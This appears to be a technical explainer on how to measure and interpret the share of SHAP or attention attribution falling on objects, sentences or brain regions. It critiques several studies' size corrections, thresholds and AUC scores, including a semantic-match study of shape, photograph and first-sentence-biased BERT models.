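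The factor of 0.8 holds for normally distributed errors. It rises to 1 if every error has the same size and falls if most errors are tiny and a few are large. Assuming that $\sigma$ is the same everywhere is a bigger problem. When an analyst samples random orders, a pixel that never changes the output gets exactly zero in every order, so it has no noise. GradientSHAP also gives exactly zero to a pixel whose gradient is always zero. KernelSHAP, however, fits a regression to a limited sample of subsets, which can give irrelevant units non-zero coefficients when the model has interactions. Some regression methods add a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, which removes much of the floor along with any small real effects.

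An analyst can check the floor by computing the values twice with different random samples. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the standard deviation of the differences between the two runs' values, divided by $\sqrt2$, estimates $\sigma$.

### Ratios and densities

The simplest correction for size is the enrichment ratio, $s/a$, where $s$ is the region's share and $a$ is its uniform share. A ratio of 1 means attribution is not concentrated in the region, while a ratio of 3 means the average unit in the region has three times the absolute SHAP value of the average unit in the whole input.

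A related correction compares the region with the rest of the input. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, do this for attention instead of SHAP values. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each token as it processes another. The study covers two models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with questions such as what colour a traffic light is. For a word in the question, such as "red", the researchers sum the attention that goes to image patches inside the traffic light's outline and divide by the attention to the whole image. They then divide the inside and outside shares by the number of patches in each area to get two densities:

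$$d_{\text{in}}=\frac{s}{|R|},\qquad d_{\text{out}}=\frac{1-s}{|N|-|R|},\qquad p=\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}}$$

Uniform attention gives equal densities and a score $p$ of 1/2, whatever the size of the object.

Veikherman and colleagues trained a classifier on the values from all layers to tell inside densities from outside ones, and so detect whether a model had located the object. Its AUC was 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The score $p$ was much less useful for detecting the object's colour, material or shape. For these, classifiers trained separately for each possible answer reached AUCs between 0.69 and 0.83, while a method that reads vocabulary rankings from the model's internal states reached 0.87 to 0.97. Correcting for size can show that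 attention concentrates on the right object, but the model may still use the object in ways the correction does not capture.

Another option is to measure how far the share has moved from the uniform share towards 100%, which is $(s-a)/(1-a)$. It gives 0 for a uniform attribution and 1 when all the mass is in the region. The corrections can disagree, as three invented regions show:

| | 60% share on half the image | 95% share on half the image | 10% share on 2% of the image |
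|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment ratio, $s/a$ | 1.2 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Inside density over outside density | 1.5 | 19 | 5.4 |
| Score $p$ | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| $(s-a)/(1-a)$ | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The small region has the highest enrichment ratio and the lowest value of $(s-a)/(1-a)$ because its pixels have unusually large values, but 90% of the attribution mass is outside it. The enrichment ratio is useful for finding a small watermark that receives unusual weight. To check whether most of the classifier's evidence is on the vehicle, it is better to use $(s-a)/(1-a)$ or compare the raw share with the uniform share.

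The enrichment ratio also cannot exceed $1/a$, because a share cannot exceed 100%. This maximum is 2 for half of the image and 50 for 2% of it. The region with 95% of the mass has a ratio of only 1.9 because its maximum is 2. Small regions can have much higher ratios, so they can dominate an average over a dataset. Three images with ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 30 have a mean of 10.9 and a median of 1.5. The score $p$ has the same maximum for every region, but small regions get close to it at a lower share. On 2% of an image, raising the share from 50% to 90% increases $p$ only from 0.98 to 0.998.

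In the earlier text example, the sentence has ten of 50 tokens in the short passage and ten of 400 in the long one. Its share falls from 79% to 28% because of dilution, and $(s-a)/(1-a)$ falls from 0.74 to 0.26. The enrichment ratio also depends on length, but in the opposite direction, rising from 3.9 to 11. Only the density comparison stays the same. The sentence's tokens average 0.03 and the others 0.002, a ratio of 15 in both passages. The density comparison is therefore the best of these corrections for comparing inputs of different lengths, although it becomes unstable when the outside density is close to zero.

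### Averaging over a sentence

Dividing a sentence's total attribution by its number of tokens seems like a natural way to compare sentences of different lengths. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this when they trace how each sentence a language model writes depends on the prompt and on its earlier sentences. They score each pair of sentences by averaging attribution over all token pairs, which adjusts for the lengths of both sentences. The token scores come from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a stand-in input to the real one, and from a combination of integrated gradients with attention. Neither method is SHAP, but the same choice between summing and averaging token scores applies to SHAP.

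Averaging SHAP values can give very different shares from summing them. Suppose one sentence has ten tokens of 0.03 each and another has 30 tokens of 0.01 each. Both sum to 0.3, so summing gives them equal shares, while averaging gives the short sentence 75% and the long one 25%. If the model is additive and the values are positive, masking either sentence lowers the output by 0.3, so the sums describe the effect of each sentence as a whole. The averages describe how important a typical token is. Adding 20 tokens with no effect to the short sentence would cut its average from 0.03 to 0.01 without changing the sentence's effect.

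Positive and negative scores can also cancel out in this study's averages. Walker and Ewetz average the raw scores, set any negative average to zero, and then normalise. A sentence with two tokens scored +0.3 and −0.3 therefore gets a share of zero, even though its attribution mass is 0.6.

The paper's perturbation methods replace a whole sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measure the change in the output, which gives one score per sentence with no division by length. A long sentence with a single decisive number keeps its full effect this way but loses most of its score under averaging. The paper's comparison of gradient and perturbation methods therefore mixes two ways of handling length.

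One of the study's evaluation scores bases the uniform share on the wrong total. The score is used on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, but its uniform share is $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of original sentences only. It counts how many original sentences have a share between half and one and a half times $1/m$. With three original sentences, that range is 1/6 to 1/2. If the prompt also has three irrelevant sentences, a completely flat attribution gives every sentence 1/6, which just reaches the lower limit, and so gets a perfect score. This happens whenever the irrelevant sentences do not outnumber the original ones. In the study's worked example, the two kinds alternate.

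The score may therefore favour diffuse attributions. Without Walker and Ewetz's graph method, integrated gradients scored 0.38 and 0.58 on the two Qwen models, while sentence replacement scored 0.19 and 0.23. Yet sentence replacement did better on both models when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in output. Using all six sentences as the baseline would set the flat value at 1/6, and the test could then require original sentences to exceed it.

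### Counting a passage if its share exceeds 1/k

A simple rule for a prompt with $k$ passages is to count a passage as important when its share is at least $1/k$. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, use this rule to test whether a language model took information from the prompt or already knew it. They fine-tuned models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from other documents. They counted a passage as information from the prompt if it had at least a sixth of the attribution, because they reasoned that removing a passage the model already knows should have little effect.

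Trinh and colleagues applied the rule to two methods. AttriBoT removes one passage at a time, so it gives each passage a single score. TokenShapley scores each token using a form of Shapley value calculated from the model's internal states. For TokenShapley, they set negative scores to zero and summed the rest over each passage without dividing by length.

When scores are summed, $1/k$ is the right uniform share only if the passages are equally long. The study starts from passages of up to 500 tokens, so length may not have mattered much, although GPT-4o then rewrote them as one continuous document, which could have changed their lengths. In the passage with sentences of 40, 15, 15, 15 and 15 tokens, if every token had the same score, the longest sentence would get 40% of the total and each of the others 15%, so only the longest would exceed the 20% threshold. Using each sentence's fraction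 of the tokens as its threshold would correct for this.

The rule can mislead even when passages are equally long. Because the shares sum to 100%, at least one of the $k$ passages always reaches the $1/k$ threshold unless every score is zero, so the rule labels a passage "important" even when the scores are pure noise. A single dominant passage can also push the rest below the threshold. If one of six passages has 60% and the others have 8% each, only the first counts as important, even if removing any of the others would change the answer.

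The labels were no better than guessing. The best result, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random labels. A different threshold would not have helped, since the AUCs were also about 0.5. This is good evidence against treating an above-uniform share as a sign that a passage gave the model new information. It does not show whether such a share identifies passages the model used, because a model can use a passage that contains nothing new to it.

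### Shapes and brain regions

Some studies use units that differ greatly in size. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides an image into connected light and dark shapes, which can be nested, and estimates one value for each shape with KernelSHAP. It labels each shape by area, from S1 for less than 1% of the image to S8 for at least half. To combine results across images, it divides each shape's value by the sum of the absolute values of all shapes in the same image, but does not divide by area.

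A shape with more pixels therefore does not get a larger value just because more terms are summed, but it may get one because masking it hides more of the picture. The size labels let an analyst compare small circles with small rectangles, although a single label can cover shapes from 1% to 5% of the image. The totals for each label and type of shape also depend on the number of shapes. Ten irregular shapes with values of 0.03 each add up to 0.3, which is more than one circle with a value of 0.2.

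Region size also affects shares computed from the heatmaps of Prabhakaran and colleagues, who add each shape's full value to every pixel it covers instead of dividing the value among the pixels. Suppose two separate shapes have equal values, and one covers 40% of the image and the other 1%. Each has a 50% share by Shapley value. Summing the heatmap's pixels would instead give the large shape 40 times the total of the small one, so the small shape's share would be 2.4%. Before summing the pixels of any heatmap, it is therefore important to check how the software converted region values into pixel values.

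The question of sums and averages also arises with brain scans. In *Deep learning for risk-based stratification of cognitively impaired individuals*, Romano, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on MRI scans to predict when people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. They computed SHAP values for the input voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. They compared the importance of voxels between risk groups and found the most conspicuous differences in the temporal lobe.

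Brain regions vary widely in volume, so their ranking can depend entirely on whether absolute SHAP values are summed or averaged. Suppose the hippocampus has 3,000 voxels with an average absolute value of 0.004, and the rest of the temporal lobe has 100,000 with an average of 0.001. The rest of the temporal lobe has the larger sum, 100 compared with 12, although the hippocampus has an average four times as high. A $1/k$ rule would not help, because the largest regions could reach the threshold even if every voxel had the same value. For the 66 regions that Romano and colleagues used in a separate analysis of brain volumes, that threshold would be 1.5%.

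Comparing the same voxels between risk groups avoids most of this problem, because the number of voxels is the same in both groups. But the higher-risk groups had less grey matter, so a difference in SHAP values could reflect differences in the scans as well as in how the network uses a region.

### Matched comparisons and random boxes

The cleanest comparison uses two models on the same input, with the same units, stand-in and box, so that the uniform share $a$ is the same for both. The enrichment ratio, the density ratio and $(s-a)/(1-a)$ then all increase with $s$, so all three rank the two models' concentration in the same order.

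That agreement may not hold when the analyst averages over images. Suppose model X has shares of 90% on an object that covers half of one image and 10% on an object that covers 2% of another, while model Y has shares of 60% and 20% on the same objects. X has the higher mean share, 50% against 40%, but Y has the higher mean enrichment ratio, 5.6 against 3.4. Reporting how often each model has the larger share avoids this conflict but ignores the size of the differences.

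Even when two models are given matched inputs, their SHAP estimates can have different amounts of error, which changes the measured share. In the 10,000-pixel example, a model with half the estimation error would have a measured share of 20% instead of 11%, even if the true share is 100% for both models. Analysts should therefore use the same sampling budget for both models and check each model's estimation error separately.

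Comparisons between explanation methods also need regions of equal area, because otherwise a method could score higher simply by showing more of the picture. In a user study with 43 participants, Prabhakaran and colleagues showed people only the part of an image that a method marked as most important and asked them to name the object. They revealed MorphoSHAP's top-ranked shape, and for each other method they revealed its highest-valued pixels until the areas were equal. Participants were right in 89.7% of cases with MorphoSHAP, 91.7% with Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method) and 85.6% with ShapBPT. Letting MorphoSHAP set the area may have slightly favoured it, but Grad-CAM still scored higher. For comparisons between an image and its caption, some researchers use similar numbers of patches and words, which a later section covers.

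When there is only one model, the analyst can compare the object's box with, say, 999 boxes of the same width and height placed at random in the same image. If 12 of the random boxes have a share at least as large as that of the object's box, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1.3%. This takes almost no extra computation, because the SHAP values have already been computed.

Random boxes also deal with part of the noise problem. In the 10,000-pixel example, the object's share is only 11%, but that is still about six times the roughly 1.8% that an empty region of the same size (200 pixels) would have.

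The comparison should move whole boxes rather than shuffle individual pixels. Neighbouring pixels often have similar SHAP values, so the shares of real boxes vary a lot from place to place. Shuffling scatters these similar values and makes the shares vary less, so almost any object would look exceptional.

The average share of the random boxes can differ from the uniform share. In a 100-by-100 image, a 20-by-20 box has 6,561 possible positions. A pixel in the centre lies in 400 of them, while a corner pixel lies in one. The uniform share is 4%, but if all the attribution mass is near the centre, random boxes will have an average share of about 6%. Photographs often have the subject in the middle, so random boxes give a more realistic baseline than the formula. For text, the equivalent is to compare a sentence with random runs of the same number of consecutive tokens.

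A low p-value shows that the box has more mass than most boxes of its size, but not that the object is the reason. Many random boxes will land on sky or bare road, which may have little effect on the classifier's output, so almost any detailed patch could have more mass than they do. Comparing the box with boxes of the same size around other objects in the image is a harder test.

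## Testing share thresholds on objects and sentences

An attribution share can be used to test a trained model if the analyst states beforehand how large it should be. Cinà and colleagues did this with hypotheses such as "at least 10% of the contribution is on the target object". They tested one image classifier on synthetic shapes, another on photographs, and two question-answering models, one of which had learned to look for answers in the first sentence. The question-answering models give the most convincing result. The conclusions about images depend on the size of the boxes and the noise in the SHAP values, neither of which the study reports.

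### Confirmation bias and semantic match

The study aims to protect people who read heatmaps from confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence because it fits what they already believe. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. When the heatmap highlights a build-up of fat in the liver, the clinician, who knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition, assumes that the model has learned this too. But the heatmap only marks pixels, and the model might be responding to something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues also cite experiments in risk assessment and real estate that found this bias among people who used model explanations.

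The underlying framework comes from a paper on healthcare, *Semantic match* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2023). *Semantic match* reproduces an example from Cynthia Rudin in which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical on the same photograph of a dog. The husky heatmap, which highlights the dog's snout and paw, looks convincing on its own.

They argue that images have this problem because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. In a medical record, the systolic blood pressure field always means the same thing, so a clinician knows what a high attribution for it refers to. In an image, only patterns of pixels have meaning, and the person looking at the heatmap supplies the pattern. Suppose someone reads a heatmap as "this marks the dog's tail". The explanation and this reading have a semantic match if the inputs that fit the reading are exactly those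 with similar explanations. To test this, an analyst would collect images with similar heatmaps and check whether the heatmaps highlight tails, then collect images with tails and check whether their heatmaps are similar.

The healthcare paper only outlines this procedure. Cinà and colleagues released a first set of experiments in July 2023 and a revised version, which added the photographs and the question-answering models, in February 2024. They published their code, but the bibliographic database dblp lists the study only as a preprint. Ludovico Deponte, who joined the team for the revised version, then wrote a thesis, *Fishing for biases* (2024), on using semantic match to look for biases.

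### Hypotheses and their two scores

Each hypothesis has the form "if A, then B", where A defines which inputs the hypothesis covers and B describes the expected explanation. For a model that classifies road scenes as safe or dangerous, a hypothesis could be that if the image contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then the box around the crossing should have at least 80% of the attribution.

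Cinà and colleagues test this with two scores based on the distance between explanations. For boxes and sentences, the distance is the difference between two shares, so an image with 40% on the target is 0.3 away from an image with 10%. A more obvious measure is the fraction of images covered by A that also satisfy B, which Zhou and co-authors call validity. Cinà and colleagues find it too crude because it ignores how the explanations are spread on either side of the cutoff.

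The median distance measures how similar the explanations are. The analyst picks a reference input $c$ that satisfies the hypothesis and computes

$$\mathrm{MD}(c)=\operatorname*{median}_i\,|s_i-s_c|$$

where $s_i$ is the share in input $i$. Because the result depends on the reference, Cinà and colleagues repeat the calculation with every input that satisfies the hypothesis and plot the spread.

The AUC measures how well the same distances predict which inputs satisfy the hypothesis. Here it is the probability that a random input satisfying the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a random input that does not satisfy it.

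Cinà and colleagues demonstrated both scores on a small table with three features. The outcome depends on $x_1x_3-(1-x_3)x_1+x_2$, so a higher $x_1$ raises the chance of a positive outcome when $x_3=1$ and lowers it when $x_3=0$. They tested whether a random forest had learned this reversal. In the first version of the study, they treated the rows with a negative $x_1$ and $x_3=0$ as the positives and measured the distance between the rows' SHAP values. The AUC was 0.99 and the median distance was 0.20.

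The hypothesis does not mention $x_2$, so they left it out of the distance. The AUC fell to 0.92 and the median distance to 0.09, which they took as a sign that the explanations were coherent after all. But leaving out a feature can never increase this kind of distance, so the median could not have gone up. Median distances are only comparable when they include the same features.

### Why a high AUC is weak evidence

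In the first version of the tabular experiment, the inputs determine which rows are positives, so an AUC of 0.99 shows that the SHAP explanations for these rows differ from those for the rest. In the image and text experiments, however, the share itself determines the positives. An image is a positive if its share reaches the cutoff, and its distance from the reference is calculated from that same share, so a high AUC is close to automatic.

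Take six invented images, a cutoff of 10%, and the image with a share of 12% as the reference:

| Share on the target | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10%? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Distance from the reference, in points | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Both positives are closer to the reference than any negative, so the AUC is 1. If the last image had 40% on the target instead of 15%, its distance would be 28 points, more than any negative's, and the AUC would fall to 0.5 even though more attribution was on the target. If all six images had shares above 10%, there would be no negatives and the AUC would be undefined, even though the hypothesis would hold for every image.

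Even random numbers score well. Suppose each share is a random number between 0% and 100%, with all values equally likely, and the cutoff is 50%. A positive with share $s$ is further from the reference $c$ than a negative with share $t$ only if $s-c>c-t$. Writing $s=(1+a)/2$, $c=(1+d)/2$ and $t=b/2$, where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are uniform between 0 and 1, this happens with probability

$$P(a+b>1+2d)=\tfrac12\int_0^1 u(1-u)\,du=\tfrac1{12}$$

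Random shares, unrelated to any model, therefore have an average AUC of 11/12, or 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.78 for a cutoff of 10% and 0.99 for a cutoff of 90%. Cinà and colleagues expect the AUC to rise with the cutoff because the positives then lie closer together. An analyst using this score should compare it with the value for random shares, not 0.5.

Some of the hypotheses also require the prediction to be correct. In the study's formal definition, this condition is part of A, so it only restricts which images the hypothesis covers. Among those images, the share still determines the label and the distance.

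Defining the positives by something other than the share would avoid the problem. In the example of the dog's tail, the analyst could test whether the share on the tail's location separates images where the tail is visible from images where something hides it.

### Synthetic shapes

Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, created a dataset called MALeViC to study whether models can learn words like "big", whose meaning depends on the context. Each scene has five to nine coloured shapes on a black background, none of them overlapping. A shape counts as big if its area is greater than

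$$T=\text{Max}-k\,(\text{Max}-\text{Min})$$

where Max and Min are the areas of the largest and smallest shapes. The value of $k$ varies randomly around 0.29, because people do not all draw the line in the same place. If the largest shape has size 120 and the smallest has size 30, the threshold is about 94, so a shape of size 100 is big. In a scene where the smallest shape is 30 and the largest is 60, a shape of size 55 is big.

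Cinà and colleagues selected scenes of squares or rectangles with exactly one red shape, and trained a small convolutional network to classify the red shape as big or small. It classified 91.5% of 200 test images correctly. That is not far from the maximum, since Pezzelle and Fernández estimate that the correct rule with $k$ fixed at 0.29 would reach only about 97% on their versions of this task.

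Cinà and colleagues mention in the first version of their paper that some heatmaps had suggested the network relied on the right shapes. They tested this with hypotheses that the red shape has at least 10% of the attribution, or less than 5%, sometimes adding a condition on whether the prediction is correct. At most 17 of the 200 test images can be used to test the hypothesis about wrong predictions. All the hypotheses had high AUCs, and the median distances were typically about 6 percentage points.

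The reference images for the "less than 5%" hypotheses have shares below 5%, so if the median distance from them is 6 points, at least half of the images have a share below 11% on the red shape. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the red shape's contribution is limited in all the explanations, but a median limits the share in only half of them.

They also conclude that all four hypotheses have a good semantic match, even though one requires a share of at least 10% and another requires the same share to be less than 5%. Both score well because most shares are within a few points of each other, so almost any reference image is close to the majority. A small median distance shows that the shares are similar across images, not that most of them satisfy the hypothesis.

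The label also depends on the largest and smallest shapes, so Cinà and colleagues measured the combined share of those two and the red shape. They used cutoffs of 30% and 15%, and found median distances of 10 to 20 points. The three shapes together usually had less than half of the attribution. Cinà and colleagues argue that the network must be using something else, since only these three shapes should affect the classification. In July 2023, they wrote that this "strongly suggests" a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that happens to predict the label in this dataset but is unrelated to the task. In the February 2024 version, they wrote that the results "prove" it. The reported accuracy and the findings for the shapes are the same in both versions.

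A share below one half has several other possible explanations. One is the noise floor, the attribution that estimation error assigns to irrelevant pixels. Suppose the three shapes cover 6% of the image and the network uses nothing else. If the average error on the other pixels is a tenth of the average value inside the shapes, the shapes receive 6 units of attribution and the rest of the image receives 9.4, so the measured share is 39%. The paper does not report the size of the errors or the areas of the shapes. It gives the version of the SHAP software, but not the estimation method or what replaced the masked pixels, and both would help in judging how large the floor might be.

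Area also affects comparisons between images. The red shape's size ranges from 40 to 110 in the original dataset. If these sizes are proportional to area and the average pixel value is the same in every image, a red shape of size 110 would have an 11% share when one of size 40 has a 4% share. The small shape would meet the "less than 5%" threshold and the large one the "at least 10%" threshold, even though the network responds equally strongly to each pixel.

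Attribution on the black background can also be valid. GradientSHAP compares each image with others from the data. If one of those has a large white square where the current image is black, the pixels there can receive attribution because the square is missing. Its absence matters because a large square would have raised the threshold and might have made the red shape small. A black baseline would avoid this attribution, since the background is already black.

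Even without noise or background effects, the premise that only three shapes should matter is wrong for Shapley values. The formula for $T$ uses only the largest and smallest areas, but a Shapley value averages over partial images in which the largest shape may be missing. Suppose a scene has a red shape of size 80 and others of sizes 30, 110 and 120, and a perfect classifier uses $k=0.29$. Keep the red shape and the smallest shape visible, and mask only the two large ones:

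| Large shapes visible | Threshold | Red shape |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 65.5 | big |
| only 110 | 86.8 | small |
| only 120 | 93.9 | small |
| both | 93.9 | small |

Either large shape is enough to make the red one small, so the two have equal Shapley values in this game. The second-largest shape gets this credit even though it is outside the three-shape region and the classifier follows the rule exactly. Scenes can have up to nine shapes, so a sizeable part of the attribution could go to shapes that do not appear in the formula.

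Checking for a low share on the red shape would also miss the most obvious shortcut, which is to ignore the context and judge the red shape only by its absolute size. A network that did this would put nearly all of its attribution on the red shape, so it would easily satisfy "at least 10% on the target" without having learned what "big" means in this dataset.

Pezzelle and Fernández looked for shortcuts more directly, by building test sets in which a particular shortcut fails. Checking whether a shape is the largest or smallest often gives the right answer, so they tested their models on scenes where the shape was neither. On the task that compares a shape with all the others, the accuracy of the two best models fell from about 94% to 87%, so the models had learned more than the shortcut. On a harder task, where the model must compare a shape only with others of the same kind, one of these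 models fell from 78% to 48%, slightly below chance, so its earlier score must have depended largely on a shortcut. A test of this kind on the network in Cinà and colleagues' study would be much better evidence of spurious reliance than the shares are.

### Vehicles and mammals in photographs

The second image experiment uses VOC2006, a collection of 5,307 photographs with boxes around 9,507 objects. The objects are vehicles, such as cars, buses and bicycles, or people and other mammals. Cinà and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to detect whether a photograph contains a vehicle, and its accuracy was 87.6%.

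The hypotheses followed the same pattern as before, with a range of cutoffs. The median distance was about 0.45 both for the hypothesis that at least 90% of the attribution is on the target objects and for the hypothesis that a correctly classified image has less than 10% on them. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network focuses substantially on the objects, as it should.

Both figures imply a median share of around one half. If the reference has a share between 90% and 100%, and nearly all other shares are lower, a median distance of 45 points puts the median share at 45% to 55%. Going up 45 points from a reference between 0% and 10% gives the same range. So in a typical photograph, about half of the attribution is inside the boxes.

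Whether that counts as focus depends on the uniform share, the fraction of the image that the boxes cover. If the boxes cover 20% of the image, a 50% share would mean that pixels inside them have four times the average value of pixels outside, but if they cover half of the image, it would mean no concentration. The study does not report box sizes, which could well be large because photographs of cars and buses are often taken from close up.

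The same gap undermines the contrast between the two image experiments. Cinà and colleagues present the photograph classifier as well behaved and the shape classifier as badly behaved, partly because the objects' shares are much higher in the photographs. But if a red square covers 2% of its image and has a 6% share, its pixels average three times the value of the image's pixels overall. If a bus covers half of its photograph and has a 50% share, its pixels only match the overall average. The shape classifier would then concentrate more on its target than the photograph classifier does.

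The boxes cause further problems. The squares and rectangles in the synthetic scenes were chosen to match their boxes closely, but a box around a bicycle includes the wall or road visible through its frame. Cinà and colleagues also describe adding up the values for all the boxes in an image, which would count pixels twice where boxes overlap.

Merging the boxes would fix this but could hide a real shortcut. People often appear on or next to bicycles and motorcycles, so a classifier might learn to detect a vehicle partly from the rider's posture. If the share included both the rider's box and the vehicle's, this shortcut would raise the share instead of lowering it. Reporting the vehicle's share separately, along with the fraction of the image the vehicle covers, would be a much better test of whether the classifier uses vehicles.

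### A bias towards the first sentence

For text, the researchers could use a bias that others had already demonstrated. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. They trained the language model BERT on part of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, using only the 28,263 questions whose answers are in the passage's first sentence.

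The resulting model performed well only on questions whose answer was in the first sentence. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 86% on these questions and 12% on the rest. Its overall F1 score was 37%, compared with 85% for BERT trained on a random sample of the same size.

Ko and colleagues also looked for the cause of the bias. F1 on the normal test set rose to about 82% when they shuffled the sentences of the training passages, and to about 81% when they cut every passage down to its first sentence, even though every training answer was still in that sentence. The bias therefore seems to come from training on long passages whose later sentences never contain the answer. They also found that the biased model's final output depended more heavily on information about the first few words.

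Cinà and colleagues trained two BERT models in a similar way. They trained the first only on questions with answers in the first sentence. They trained the second on a set of about the same size, with equal numbers of questions with answers in the first, second, third, fourth, and fifth or later sentences. As expected, the first model did well on first-sentence answers and poorly on the normal validation set, while the second did about equally well on both.

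#### From token values to sentence percentages

For each token of the predicted answer, Cinà and colleagues summed the SHAP values in each sentence, converted the sums to percentages, and averaged the percentages for the answer's start and end. If the answer had several tokens, they averaged again over those tokens.

This last step gives weight to outputs that hardly affect the prediction. For a five-token answer, the model's choice depends on the start probability of the first token and the end probability of the fifth. The procedure averages ten sets of percentages, including one for the probability that the answer starts at its last token. Most of these other probabilities may be close to zero, but normalising gives each set the same weight. Using only the two probabilities that selected the answer would be simpler and more faithful to the model's decision.

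The paper also does not say whether the sentence sums use absolute values. If they don't, strong positive and negative effects within a sentence could partly cancel out, making its percentage smaller than its attribution share.

Cinà and colleagues left the question out of the percentages and also had to drop about 10% of the validation examples because of a bug in the SHAP software. When a question contained a proper name, the software sometimes split it into tokens inconsistently and produced a masked text of the wrong length. They dropped the same kind of example for both models, so the bug is unlikely to explain a difference between them. But the results may apply less well to questions about named people and places.

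#### The difference between the two models

In the study's histogram, the biased model usually had more than 50% of its attribution on the first sentence, while the unbiased model most often had between 10% and 20%. Both models sometimes had more than 90%, and Cinà and colleagues expect that in these cases the answer is in the first sentence.

They tested three kinds of hypothesis, with cutoffs from 0% to 100%. For the plain hypothesis that the first sentence has at least a given share, the biased model's median distance was small and stable, reached its minimum at a cutoff of 50%, and rose to 0.4 at higher cutoffs. The unbiased model's distances rose steadily and varied much more. The biased model's AUC dropped at 50% because many of its shares lay just above or below that cutoff. The unbiased model's AUC was low at 10% for the same reason. The histogram shows the most common shares more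 directly than these curves do.

Another hypothesis covered questions that the model answered wrongly and whose answers were not in the first sentence. The biased model's shares again clustered around 50%. The last hypothesis was a check on questions that the model answered correctly from the first sentence, where a high share is appropriate for any model. The two models behaved similarly on these questions.

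This comparison avoids most of the problems in the image experiments. Both models received the same passages, divided into the same tokens and sentences, so the first sentence has the same uniform share for both. In a passage with six equally long sentences, that share would be 17%, which is about the unbiased model's usual share. The biased model's share is several times higher. Estimation error might differ between the models, but it could create a gap this large only if it almost completely overwhelmed the unbiased model's values. Most importantly, the researchers knew from the training data and the F1 scores which model was biased.

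Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) argue in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that attribution methods can favour particular words or positions regardless of the input's meaning. If SHAP favoured early tokens, a high first-sentence share in a single model might be an artefact. In two models with the same architecture, this bias would probably raise both shares and could not easily explain the difference between them.

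The difference supports only a limited conclusion, because the SHAP values explain the answer that each model predicts. When a model predicts "gold", masking that word will naturally have a large effect on the probability that the answer starts there. The sentence that contains the prediction is therefore likely to have a high share in any model. In one example from the paper, the biased model predicts "50" and the unbiased one correctly predicts "gold", so each model's attribution could be expected to favour the sentence around its own answer.

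The check on correctly answered first-sentence questions supports this interpretation. When both models correctly answered from the first sentence, their shares were similar, even though only one had learned to choose answers from there regardless of the question. So the share seems to depend more on where the predicted answer is than on why the model chose it. An analyst who didn't know how the models were trained could get the same warning without SHAP by counting how often each model's answers come from the first sentence.

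Shares could still add information when the location of the answer is less revealing. For instance, a model might mark an answer in the third sentence but rely on a name in the first to decide which of two dates to mark. The first sentence's share could show this reliance, which a count of answer positions would miss. The study's hypotheses do not test such cases separately.

### Dependence on faithful explanations

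Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes SHAP values are reasonably faithful to the model. They tested only SHAP. They also found that results can change with the wording of a hypothesis. Making a hypothesis more specific did not always give clearer scores.

The question-answering experiment partly tests the assumption, because the bias was known in advance and the shares matched it. The experiments on shapes and photographs have no independent check. If the share on the red shape is low, the network may be ignoring the shape, or SHAP may be underestimating its effect.

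Other researchers test faithfulness by constructing inputs for which the right attribution is known. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) modifies ordinary datasets so that only certain features can predict the label, which the next section covers for images. For text, *TextFocus* (2024) combines sentences from different classes into one passage. An explanation for one class should then put its attribution on the sentences from that class. Of six methods compared on three classification tasks, integrated gradients did best overall when the amount of computation was taken into account. Unlike a cutoff on the share alone, this test can show that an explanation is wrong, because each sentence's class is known beforehand.

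## Image experiments with planted watermarks and known answers

Cinà and colleagues trusted SHAP and judged a classifier by the share of attribution on an object. Researchers who develop explanation methods often assume instead that a good classifier uses the object, and treat a larger share on it as evidence that the heatmap is accurate. A low share could therefore reflect a flaw in either the classifier or the heatmap. An experimenter can tell which by planting a cue, such as a watermark, and controlling whether the classifier has any reason to use it.

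### Grading a heatmap by the object's share

The pointing game checks whether the highest-valued pixel of a heatmap falls inside the object's box. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, extended it to the whole heatmap with an energy-based pointing game, which divides the heatmap's sum inside the box by its sum over the image. This ratio is the attribution share if no values are negative. They used 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and left out any in which the object filled more than half the frame. Their own method, Score-CAM, had 63.7% of its total inside the box, compared with 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 44.7% for integrated gradients. They did not test SHAP.

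These scores are hard to interpret without the average size of the boxes, and they vary a lot between studies. *Shap-CAM* (2022) repeats the game for a method based on Shapley values, using 2,000 images from the same collection and the same type of network. Score-CAM got only 40.10% this time, and the new method got 40.45%. That lead seems negligible when Score-CAM's result differs by more than 23 points between the two papers.

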